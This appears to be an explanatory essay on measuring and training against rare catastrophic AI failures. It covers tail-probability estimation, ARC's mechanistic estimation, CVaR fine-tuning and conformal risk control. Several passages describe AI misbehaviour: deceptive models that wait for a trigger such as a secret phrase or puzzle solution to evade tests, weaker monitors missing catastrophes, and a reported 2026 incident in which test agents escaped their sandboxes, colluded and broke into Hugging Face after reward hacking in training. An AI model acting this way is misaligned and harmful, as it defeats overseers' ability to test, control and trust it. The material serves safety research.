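| Reply length reached | Share of the current set of prompts | Estimated share of all random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

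The result is about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 replies to reach it. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one reply of that length, too few for a reliable estimate.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong replies and for replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both faults waste computing power, but neither is catastrophic. When all ten models received prompts from the same source, the probability of a 20,000-token reply ranged from about 1 in 760 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts. For GPT-5.4, at its highest tested reasoning effort, the estimate was about 1 in 76. In nearly all of its longest replies, it used the whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

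The prompts in these tests are unlike ordinary requests. The team generated random numbers and used the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model to turn them into 40-token strings. When it sent these strings to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73%. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which can shift the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of a 20,000-token reply was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.93% with another. The team therefore describes its results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

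The team checked its method against direct sampling in four cases, running the method five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The team claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. The derivation also assumes that a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. This was true in the open-weight tests but not in the tests on GPT-5.4 and Claude, which used the providers' default random sampling.

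In principle, if each stage made the event ten times rarer, 12 stages would be enough to estimate a probability of one in a trillion from about 10,900 replies, compared with the 3 trillion clean tests that the rule of three requires. But errors would compound over the stages. If every factor were 20% too high, the final estimate would be almost nine times too high.

Sequential simulation also needs milder events that lead towards the severe one. A prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a useful starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. System B's ordinary $1 failures don't provide such a starting point, because they need not have anything in common with its $100 billion disaster. The method would have the same difficulty with a model that behaved normally unless the prompt contained one secret phrase, since all prompts without the phrase would receive the same low score.

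*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related technique from statistical physics. It keeps the prompt fixed and searches among possible replies. The program cuts a reply part-way, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result under a rule that favours extreme scores. The team can combine runs that favour extremes to different degrees to correct for this bias and estimate the original probabilities.

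They demonstrated it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They also studied replies to which the model assigns unusually high or low probability. These measures need no specialist knowledge of AI safety, and the model is small enough to sample millions of times. Applying the technique to a dangerous behaviour in a large model would require far more computing and a suitable score for that behaviour.

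### Why searching for failures cannot rule them out

Importance sampling and sequential simulation have to produce failures before they can estimate their probability. The Alignment Research Center wants to remove this requirement. A search that finds no catastrophic input doesn't prove that none exists, because it covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

The model might also behave well only because it suspects a test. The centre is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system with harmful aims pretends to be safe during training so that it can act on them later. Even a very capable deceiver would probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it did so once in a billion tests, and an honest model would essentially never choose to cause a catastrophe, both would almost certainly pass a million tests. A good estimate of the probability of catastrophe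 would still reveal the difference, and it would not have to be precise, because a deliberate catastrophe from the deceptive model should be far more likely than an accidental one from the honest model.

A red team searches for inputs that make a model fail. Its way of generating inputs defines a probability distribution, even if the team never finds a failure. Under this approach, the centre wants the team to supply that process so it can calculate how likely the process is to find a failure.

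### Calculating a probability layer by layer

A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through a sequence of layers. In the layer-by-layer approach, the analyst starts with a distribution of inputs, approximates the resulting distribution of activations in the first layer, uses that to approximate the distribution in the second, and so on to the output. If the last part of the network is a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or safe, the calculation ends with an estimated probability of catastrophe. A simple version assumes that the activations in each layer follow a multivariate normal distribution and tracks their averages and how they vary together.

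Such a calculation can estimate the probability of an event that no one has seen. The centre imagines a detector that raises an alarm only when an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate internal feature drives each direction, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This figure is correct only if the features are independent. If one cause activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

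The centre considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, partly because it can lose information about such connections. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next calculates it again and checks that the two answers match. They always will, but an estimator that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was calculated will treat the two as separate coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

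There is probably also no practical way to make accurate estimates for every possible network, because the general problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The centre hopes that estimates can still be good enough to detect a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

### Results on small and random networks

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods of this kind with importance sampling. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and always produced the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The task was to estimate the probability that a random input would make the model produce a particular token, when the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

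The paper's version of importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to estimate how often the rare token would be the model's top-ranked output. With limited compute, both methods did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Wu and Hilton use a hash function to explain why extrapolation might still be worth pursuing. A hash function scrambles its input into a number that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. If a model misbehaves only when this number is one particular value out of a trillion trillion possibilities, no search is likely to find an input that triggers the misbehaviour. Someone who recognised the hash function inside the network could still estimate the probability of misbehaviour at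 about one in a trillion trillion.

*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center's work shifted in 2025 towards a more concrete goal, predicting a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. The centre reported an early success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network, with random weights and no training. The method tracks averages, variation and the most important departures from a normal distribution through the layers, without running the network on any input.

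*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of this work by the Alignment Research Center, compares the new method with sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The new method was more accurate for the same amount of arithmetic over a wide range of computing budgets. In some cases it matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because the team had not optimised the code.

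The new method's advantage over direct sampling was larger for rare events. Using about as much computing as N direct samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% of the true value. For a million samples, that would be a probability of 1 in 100 million.

A network with random weights has not learned anything, including how to deceive. Training creates patterns among the weights that can strongly affect rare outputs, and the current method does not track them. The centre suggests giving the estimator extra information about which patterns to follow and updating it at each training step, but has not shown that this works. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the centre to improve it. The contest page calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The centre's executive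 director calls the programme an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

Even a perfect estimator would depend on the input distribution it was given. A deceptive model might wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve after release. If the chosen distribution gave that signal a negligible probability, the estimated probability of failure would be negligible too, even if the signal were almost certain to arrive in practice.

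### Recognising a catastrophe

All of these methods need a rule for deciding which outcomes are bad. A program can detect runaway length by counting tokens. To identify harmful answers, Angell and colleagues used an AI judge, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Importance sampling does not correct these mistakes, because it estimates the probability that the judge will flag an answer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, false alarms will account for about 99% of the estimated probability.

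Missed catastrophes can make the estimated probability far too low, or even zero. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine a stronger one's proposed actions. The weaker system would get extra time and could question the stronger one and run its own experiments. If it recognises 1 catastrophic action in 100, the estimate will be about 100 times too low but still above zero. If only the stronger system can recognise a certain kind of catastrophe, the estimate for that kind will be zero.

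The Alignment Research Center wrote in 2024 that it did not know how to build a reliable detector. It had not made this a priority, because it thought the estimation methods were more likely to fail. Its later agenda still requires a detector. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, even if the function is too slow for practical use.

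A catastrophe that unfolds over many actions is harder to define than one harmful answer. An AI agent might grant itself access to a payment network, change a setting and switch off a backup. Each step could be routine maintenance, but together they could cause an outage, depending on their order and the state of the network. A judge that reads each action separately could approve all three. Even with the full record, it would have to predict how the network would respond.

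Angell and colleagues outline how importance sampling could be extended to longer interactions. They would simulate the user's replies and multiply the ratios p/q from each of the model's turns to get one weight for the whole conversation. Simulating the user adds another source of error, and the weights can become extremely uneven. If the ratio at each turn were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the weights after 20 turns would range from about one in a million to more than 3,000. A few conversations could then determine most of the estimate. The problem could be worse for agents, whose tasks may involve hundreds of steps.

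## Whether reducing common failures also reduces catastrophic ones

No method can yet measure the chance that a large AI model will cause a catastrophe, so developers mostly track the failures they can count. A drop in those failures is evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the two kinds of failure share causes.

Suppose a system's failures have several causes. Cause i produces λᵢ failures a year, and a fraction qᵢ of them turn into catastrophes. Then

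failures per year = Σ λᵢ

catastrophes per year = Σ λᵢqᵢ

Suppose a system fails 1,000,000 times a year. In 990,000 of these failures it misreads a customer's question, which never leads to catastrophe. In the other 10,000 it exceeds its permissions, and one in a million of these errors ends in catastrophe, or about one a century. Fixing every misread question would cut the failure rate by 99% and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, while halving the permission errors would cut the failure rate by only 0.5% but halve the risk.

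### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). An outside panel set up by BP and led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had greatly reduced injuries to workers but had not emphasised process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Measures that prevent common injuries, such as handrails, don't address process hazards such as corroded pipes. The panel said BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe (quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*).

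According to CBS News, the Chemical Safety Board found a similar problem at the federal workplace regulator, whose focus on inspecting sites with high injury rates drew attention away from rarer, catastrophic accidents.

The Texas City refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion and many releases of hazardous material, according to the board's findings in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). The Baker panel also found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. The injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, but leaks and near misses could have been a better one. Investigators who already know about a disaster can easily overestimate how clear the warnings were, but hindsight hardly accounts for the 23 earlier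 deaths.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 firms run the same AI model. Local problems stop each firm's system on 1 day in 100, independently of the others, and a fault in the model stops all 1,000 systems on 1 day in 1,000. Each system fails on about 1.1% of days.

If the firms remove 90% of their local problems, each system's failure rate falls by about 82%, to 0.2%, but all the systems still fail together about once every 2.7 years. Fixing the shared fault instead would end these mass outages but barely change any firm's failure rate, so a firm that looks only at its own record has little reason to prefer that fix. The problem grows when most firms depend on a few model providers.

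### More reliability, more authority

Owners often give a system more authority once it becomes more reliable. A company might let an AI agent approve refunds of up to $100 when it wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 requests. If the error rate falls to 1 in 100,000, the company might raise the limit to $100,000. If every wrong refund is for the maximum amount, the expected loss per request rises from 10 cents to $1, and the largest single loss becomes 1,000 times bigger. Staff may also stop checking a system that rarely makes mistakes.

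The company could keep the $100 limit even with the better error rate, and it would then get the full safety benefit. Whether greater reliability lowers the risk of large losses therefore depends partly on how owners respond to the improvement.

### The climber who is certain to fall

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the more radical argument that safety measures can make AI more dangerous by postponing its first serious failure. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without it she would break a few bones, but the extra height could make the fall fatal.

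Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Smaller errors, such as an incorrect refund, do not count, but preventing them could still matter to the argument. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

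A simple model, which is not in their paper, shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that each year brings the first failure with probability p, if it has not happened already. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by 10% with each year of delay. If the danger lasts forever, the expected damage from the first failure is

Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1) × 1.1^(t−1) = p / (1 − 1.1(1 − p)), with t running from 1 to infinity

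At p = 20%, the expected damage is about 1.7 units. If safety measures halve p to 10%, it rises to 10 units, because failure is still certain but tends to come later, when it does more damage. If the danger instead ends after ten years, perhaps because engineers find a permanent solution, halving p lowers the expected damage from 1.20 units to 0.96, because many failures never happen. With these numbers, halving p reduces the expected damage if the danger lasts 15 years or less and increases it if the danger lasts longer.

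Cappelen and colleagues expect optimists to reply that safety could improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. They add that even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and later lapses would do more damage. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but weaker reasons to think that a failure killing 10,000 people is certain. The paper offers no measurements to support its third premise.

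Another reply is that minimising the size of the first disaster is the wrong goal. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster larger but still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but they point out that the village's destruction might have led the town to protect itself. Similarly, a small AI disaster could prevent a larger one by frightening people into taking precautions. Whether it would do so depends on how institutions respond to warnings.

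They also discuss measures that reduce the damage from a failure. They doubt these could keep pace with very powerful AI, but accept that some would be worth having. In the climbing analogy, one such measure is fixing handles to the cliff, which would let the climber go higher but could also slow her fall.

### Small changes near a threshold

Damage may also jump instead of growing by a steady 10% a year. Suppose a network of AI agents handles any load up to a certain threshold and collapses above it. If the daily peak load follows a normal distribution and the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean, the network collapses about once in 86 years. If the mean load rises by one standard deviation, it collapses about once every two years. The rate of ordinary errors on other days could stay the same.

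Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to show that crossings of this kind produce heavy-tailed losses. In the paper's model, a control parameter c, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. There is no loss while c stays below a critical value c*. Above it, in the main example, the loss grows as a power of the distance from c*:

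loss = k(c − c*)^r, so P(loss > y) = P(c > c* + (y/k)^(1/r))

where k and r are positive constants. Perrier's theorem assumes that the added term, (y/k)^(1/r), shrinks to zero as y grows, but in this formula it grows. The chance of a huge loss therefore depends on how often c goes far beyond the threshold. If c can exceed c* only slightly, the losses have a maximum. The model contains no data from AI systems, so it does not show that they have such thresholds, only why a record of smooth improvement would not rule them out.

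### Shared causes and near misses

In anaesthesia, rare and severe harms became less common as practitioners learned from past failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded to rising premiums in the 1970s by pooling confidential claims, looking for recurring causes and promoting safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. The death rate fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to about 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Over the same period, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%.

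If the rate of milder injuries had fallen while the rate of deaths stayed the same, deaths would have made up a growing share of claims. Their share could also have fallen because more patients claimed for minor injuries, but the tenfold drop in mortality does not depend on who filed a claim. Other medical advances may account for some of that drop. A mistake in anaesthesia also usually harms one patient, so the example provides little evidence about failures that harm thousands of people at once. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because a single accident can harm many people. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US plant operators began inspecting one another's plants and pooling incident data, and serious incidents such as partial core melts declined sharply, according to the same blueprint.

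Near misses are useful evidence because they are much more common than disasters. If the last safeguard works 99 times in 100, engineers will see about 99 near misses for every disaster. Halving the number of events that reach this safeguard also halves the number of disasters, as long as the safeguard works as well as before. That condition can fail when one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

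A small failure warns of a larger one only if they share a cause, and removing that cause makes both rarer. Repairs are dangerous when they hide the symptom and leave the cause in place, because the larger failure is still possible and there is less warning of it. For example, a filter that deletes an agent's suspicious messages would reduce the number of reported failures without changing what the agent tries to do.

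### How far testing and repair can go

Large software companies release programs with many bugs and fix them as users complain. This works because most bugs do little harm. How reliable a product must be depends on its use. A text editor that loses one document in 100,000 may be acceptable, but a payment system that causes a national crisis once in 100,000 days probably is not. Developers can reach the required reliability by testing and repair if failures at that level are still common enough to find.

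The number of possible faults is one reason for pessimism. A system with 100 components has about 1.2 billion possible groups of six components. If many of these groups could each fail in their own way, engineers who fixed one combination at a time would never make much progress. But most of the risk is not necessarily spread among these many faults. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian pushing a bicycle for a cyclist has a weakness in recognising objects, and one improvement there could prevent accidents in thousands of situations.

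Fixing individual faults works well when a few of them cause most of the risk. Suppose ten faults cause 90% of a system's catastrophic risk, and a billion much rarer faults cause the rest. Fixing the ten would make a catastrophe ten times less likely. Reducing the risk much further would require a change that affects many of the remaining faults together, such as a simpler design or a strict limit on what the system can do.

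A more capable AI system might handle unfamiliar situations well without developers having to fix each one separately. Any system able to cause a global catastrophe would probably need this ability, since it would have no past example to copy. That makes a catastrophe through incompetence less likely. But a system can get better at predicting the world without getting better goals, for example if a few very large errors in its training reward taught it the wrong goal. Making fewer mistakes would then make the system more effective at doing harm.

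### Incidents per unit of use

In the insurance blueprint, Trout and colleagues made one of the few attempts to compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. Their incident index averages publicly reported incidents, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. Their usage index averages the number of Gemini users, ChatGPT users and ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist.

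| Index | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Range when any one series is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents relative to usage | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% on this measure. This ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series. The exception left out both public incidents and lawsuits, so it relied on company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023.

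The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. OpenAI is the only company for which the blueprint compares incidents and use directly. Its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Better detection also raises the number of violations found, even if the product has not become worse.

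The incident index counts misuse that a company stopped and unproven claims in court alongside actual harm. The blueprint says public databases probably miss a growing share of incidents, which would make the improvement look too large. It also argues that counting prevented harms makes the improvement look too small, but this is true only if prevented harms grew faster than actual ones. The usage index includes text that Google's models generate automatically in search results, and a growing amount of the hidden reasoning that models do before they answer. The blueprint warns that the ratio does not show how losses are distributed.

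The fall in the ratio may be real, but the incident index almost quadrupled. If the share of incidents that become catastrophic had stayed the same, the number of catastrophes would have almost quadrupled too. For the yearly risk to stay level, that share would have had to fall by about 73%.

The blueprint describes "signs of thickening tails" in the size of the largest losses. Its examples include an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, a 2025 lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and a growing number of wrongful-death suits. It also cites experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability.

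More incidents would produce larger record losses even if the distribution of losses stayed the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1, the typical largest loss would be about 3.3 times bigger with 3.77 times as many incidents. The rise from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is far larger, but these are selected examples, and the size of the rise depends on the starting point. In 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT, faulty trading software at Knight Capital caused such large losses in about 45 minutes that the firm could not survive on its own. The examples show that AI products can now be involved in costly disputes, but not how fast the probability of a large loss is changing.

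### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents in these tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to copies of one unreleased model.

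The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and together the agents did things that none could have done alone. Multiplying the failure rates of separate agents would not have predicted this, because one agent's behaviour changed what the others did.

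The incident also supports the view that common and severe failures share causes. OpenAI traces it partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating. Simple versions, such as looking up an answer on a public website, are common. A training run that contributed to the unreleased model had rewarded more elaborate cheating, which became more frequent during the run. OpenAI says it had already invested heavily in finding and fixing such shortcuts, but fixing the simple cases had evidently not removed the model's tendency to cheat.

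Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to more of this activity, but they decided the test did not need to stop. As at Texas City, having near misses to learn from was not enough to prevent a more serious failure.

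OpenAI later tested the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in public use, and found that its tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. Safeguards intended for ordinary use can therefore also make a severe failure less likely, although OpenAI designed the test after it knew which behaviour to look for. METR did not assess the safeguards. It took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the long records. The breach was serious but far short of a mass-casualty disaster, so it is better evidence of how such failures begin than of how large they can become.

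### Telling whether the two move together

Developers could test whether common and severe failures share a cause. OpenAI says it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, instead of cheating. Developers could give the same difficult tasks to versions of a model with and without this training, and count both ordinary cheating and attempts to break into other systems. If both fell tenfold, that would be strong evidence of a shared cause. If only cheating fell, the training would have reduced the common failure but not the severe one. The test tasks would have to differ from the training tasks, because the model might have learned to behave well only in familiar situations.

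Tracking the share of deployment failures that are severe can help show whether reducing common failures also reduces catastrophic ones. Suppose a system has 1,000,000 failures in a year, of which 40 cost more than $1 million. The next year, with the same amount of use, it has 100,000 failures. If severe failures fell in proportion to all failures, there should be about 4, and if the two were unrelated, about 40. These outcomes would be easy to tell apart, since a system that averages 4 severe failures a year would have more than 10 in less than 1% of years. If the first year had only one severe failure, the predictions would be 0.1 and 1, which a single year of data could not distinguish. Developers would also need to record how much money or access each system controlled, since severity might rise because the owner gave the system more authority.

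Detecting failures that happen together requires data from many users. When failures are independent and rare, the variance of the daily count is about equal to its mean. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the variance was about 90 times the mean before the firms fixed their local problems and about 500 times the mean afterwards. The ratio rose even though each firm failed less often, because the shared fault caused a larger proportion of the remaining failures. Detecting this pattern would require pooling the firms' records over several years, because the mass outage happens only once in 1,000 days.

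Investigations could also trace severe failures back to their causes. METR has called for independent investigations of this kind, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* describes a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If most severe failures followed milder ones with the same cause, fixing the milder ones early should prevent many of the severe ones, but if most did not, developers would need other protection. Investigators would also have to count how often the same minor failures led to nothing worse, because studying only disasters would exaggerate how useful minor failures are as warnings.

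## Training and tuning models against their worst outcomes

If fixing common failures leaves the severe ones in place, developers can try to train against the severe ones directly. Ordinary training gives severe failures very little weight.

### Why average loss neglects rare cases

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a loss. In this setting a loss is a score for how bad an output is, not a sum of money. When the goal is a low average loss, the direction of each step is an average too:

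gradient of average loss = Σ (share of cases of kind i) × (gradient of the loss on kind i)

Suppose that training scores an ordinary mistake as 1 and a disaster as 100.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Loss per case | Contribution to average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary mistake | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Disaster | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |

Making ordinary mistakes 1% rarer lowers the average loss by as much as eliminating disasters. If each training step uses 1,000 cases, about 999 of every 1,000 steps contain no disaster.

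An average would give disasters enough weight if the loss measured their full harm. In dollars, System B's disaster made up 99% of its expected loss. But training scores rarely span as wide a range as dollar losses do. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a reply that gets someone killed can score no worse than a vicious insult.

### Minimising expected shortfall

One remedy is to minimise expected shortfall (CVaR), the average loss within the worst share of cases. Researchers often use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For a loss L and a confidence level c,

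ES(c) = minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊] / (1 − c) }

where (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold t, or zero if it does not.

Take ten equally likely losses: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 18 and 60. Their average is 10. With c = 0.8, the expected shortfall is the average of the worst two, which is 39. The formula gives the same answer:

| Threshold t | Total excess over t | t + (excess / 10) / 0.2 |
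|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 72 | 40 |
| 6 | 66 | 39 |
| 12 | 54 | 39 |
| 18 | 42 | 39 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 |

Raising t by 1 adds 1 to the total and subtracts 0.5 for every loss that remains above t. The total therefore falls when three losses are above t and rises when only one is. It is lowest when exactly two losses, the worst 20%, are above t.

A training program can adjust the threshold t and the model together, in small steps. Each loss above t has a weight of 1/2 and every other loss has a weight of zero, whereas an average gives each of the ten losses a weight of 1/10.

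This changes which improvements training makes. Halving the eight smaller losses lowers the average from 10 to 8.9 but leaves the expected shortfall at 39. Cutting the largest loss from 60 to 50 while adding 2 to each of the eight smaller ones raises the average to 10.6 but lowers the expected shortfall to 34. Ordinary training would make the first change, and CVaR training would make the second.

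However, this extra weight is limited. Training on only the worst 20% of cases multiplies the weight of each by five, so a one-in-a-million disaster gets a weight of 1 in 200,000. To raise that to 1 in 10, a developer would have to train on only the worst 1 in 100,000 cases, and the model would learn from just ten of every million replies.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Higher scores are better, so the tail risk lies in the replies with the lowest scores.

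Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted this process to the tail. They first train the model on every reply in a batch, so that it learns from successful ones, then gradually drop the better replies until only the lowest-scoring share remains.

The risk-averse version of RLHF was tested on GPT-2, an old and small model. In one task the model had to finish film reviews on a positive note, and in two others it had to continue online text without being toxic. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the untrained model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The last two figures are averages over three training runs, which varied a good deal. Scores on the hardest toxicity prompts also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 in one task and from 2.56 to 2.83 in the other, where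 higher means less toxic.

The risk-averse model also scored higher on average than ordinary RLHF across the full range of prompts. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of normal text, rose by about 7% with GPT-2 and 4% with the larger GPT-J. Training on the worst 20% of replies instead of the worst 40% raised both the reward and the perplexity.

These results are limited evidence about rare failures because Chaudhary and colleagues defined the tail by how negative or toxic the opening text was. The scores are therefore averages over hard prompts, not over the model's worst replies. The reward was also crude. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the trained model went on to say that the acting was fantastic, which earns a high sentiment score but makes little sense.

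A later study, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured the worst replies themselves. It used the earlier team's method to train separate copies of a very small model, Pythia-70M, on different shares of its worst replies. The table compares a copy trained on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training, with one trained on the worst 10%. Higher scores are better in every row.

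| Task | Average of worst 20%: trained on worst 90% | Average of worst 20%: trained on worst 10% | Average of worst 80%: trained on worst 90% | Average of worst 80%: trained on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.74 | 9.14 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.292 | −0.105 | −0.094 | −0.086 |

Tail results improved on all three tasks. The broader measure got worse only for film reviews, where it fell by 0.10, a small drop compared with the spread of about 0.25 between training runs. These results suggest that guarding against bad replies did little harm to performance elsewhere, although a model with 70 million parameters provides only weak evidence about current systems.

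Liu and colleagues also built a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input. It learns the threshold t for each prompt and level, using the formula above. It scored almost as well as models trained separately for each level and took about 8% longer to train than one of them. An operator could choose a high level of caution for medical advice and a lower one for fiction. Because someone could also lower the level where caution is needed, the team recommends restricting the range in high-stakes uses. No accepted rule exists for choosing the level.

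The strictest setting in their training covered the worst 10% of replies, which is 100 million a year for a system that gives a billion. That is very different from covering the worst 1% of years, in which a single reply might cause nearly all the loss.

### Prompts and cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

Developers can also limit a model's worst outcomes without changing its parameters, for example by choosing its system prompt carefully. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) tests several candidate system prompts on a sample of queries. For each prompt, it calculates an upper bound on a chosen measure of risk, such as VaR or expected shortfall, and discards the prompts whose bound is too high. The developer then picks the most helpful of the remaining prompts.

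In one chatbot test, researchers required at least 92.5% of replies to score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, with 95% confidence. They compared 20 prompts on 3,500 queries. The prompt with the best average helpfulness broke the limit on new queries, while the one they selected with their method stayed within it. The selected prompt was somewhat less helpful on average.

With the rejected prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile suggested putting a bomb in a roller coaster, while the model refused the same request with the chosen prompt. But this was a limit on VaR, so it did not restrict how bad the remaining 7.5% of replies could be.

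In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set a cutoff instead of a prompt. ("Conformal" methods use past data to give guarantees that hold without assumptions about how the model works.) An automatic scorer rates every reply, and the system keeps generating replies until one scores below the cutoff. To set the cutoff, the team has people rate replies to a sample of prompts, then uses those ratings to find the loosest cutoff that keeps expected shortfall, as people would judge it, under a target.

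The automatic scorer's ratings do not have to match human ratings. If they match poorly, the method compensates with a stricter cutoff, so the system has to generate more replies before one passes. If 1 reply in 4 passes for a given prompt, the system generates four on average.

The team tested this on toxic text from LLaMA 2 7B, using 10,000 prompts. To save money, they used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a deliberately skewed version of it as the automatic scorer. For tails ranging from the worst 50% of cases to the worst 10%, the method kept expected shortfall under the target on new prompts. Two older ways of calculating the bound also met the target but were stricter than necessary and needed more replies.

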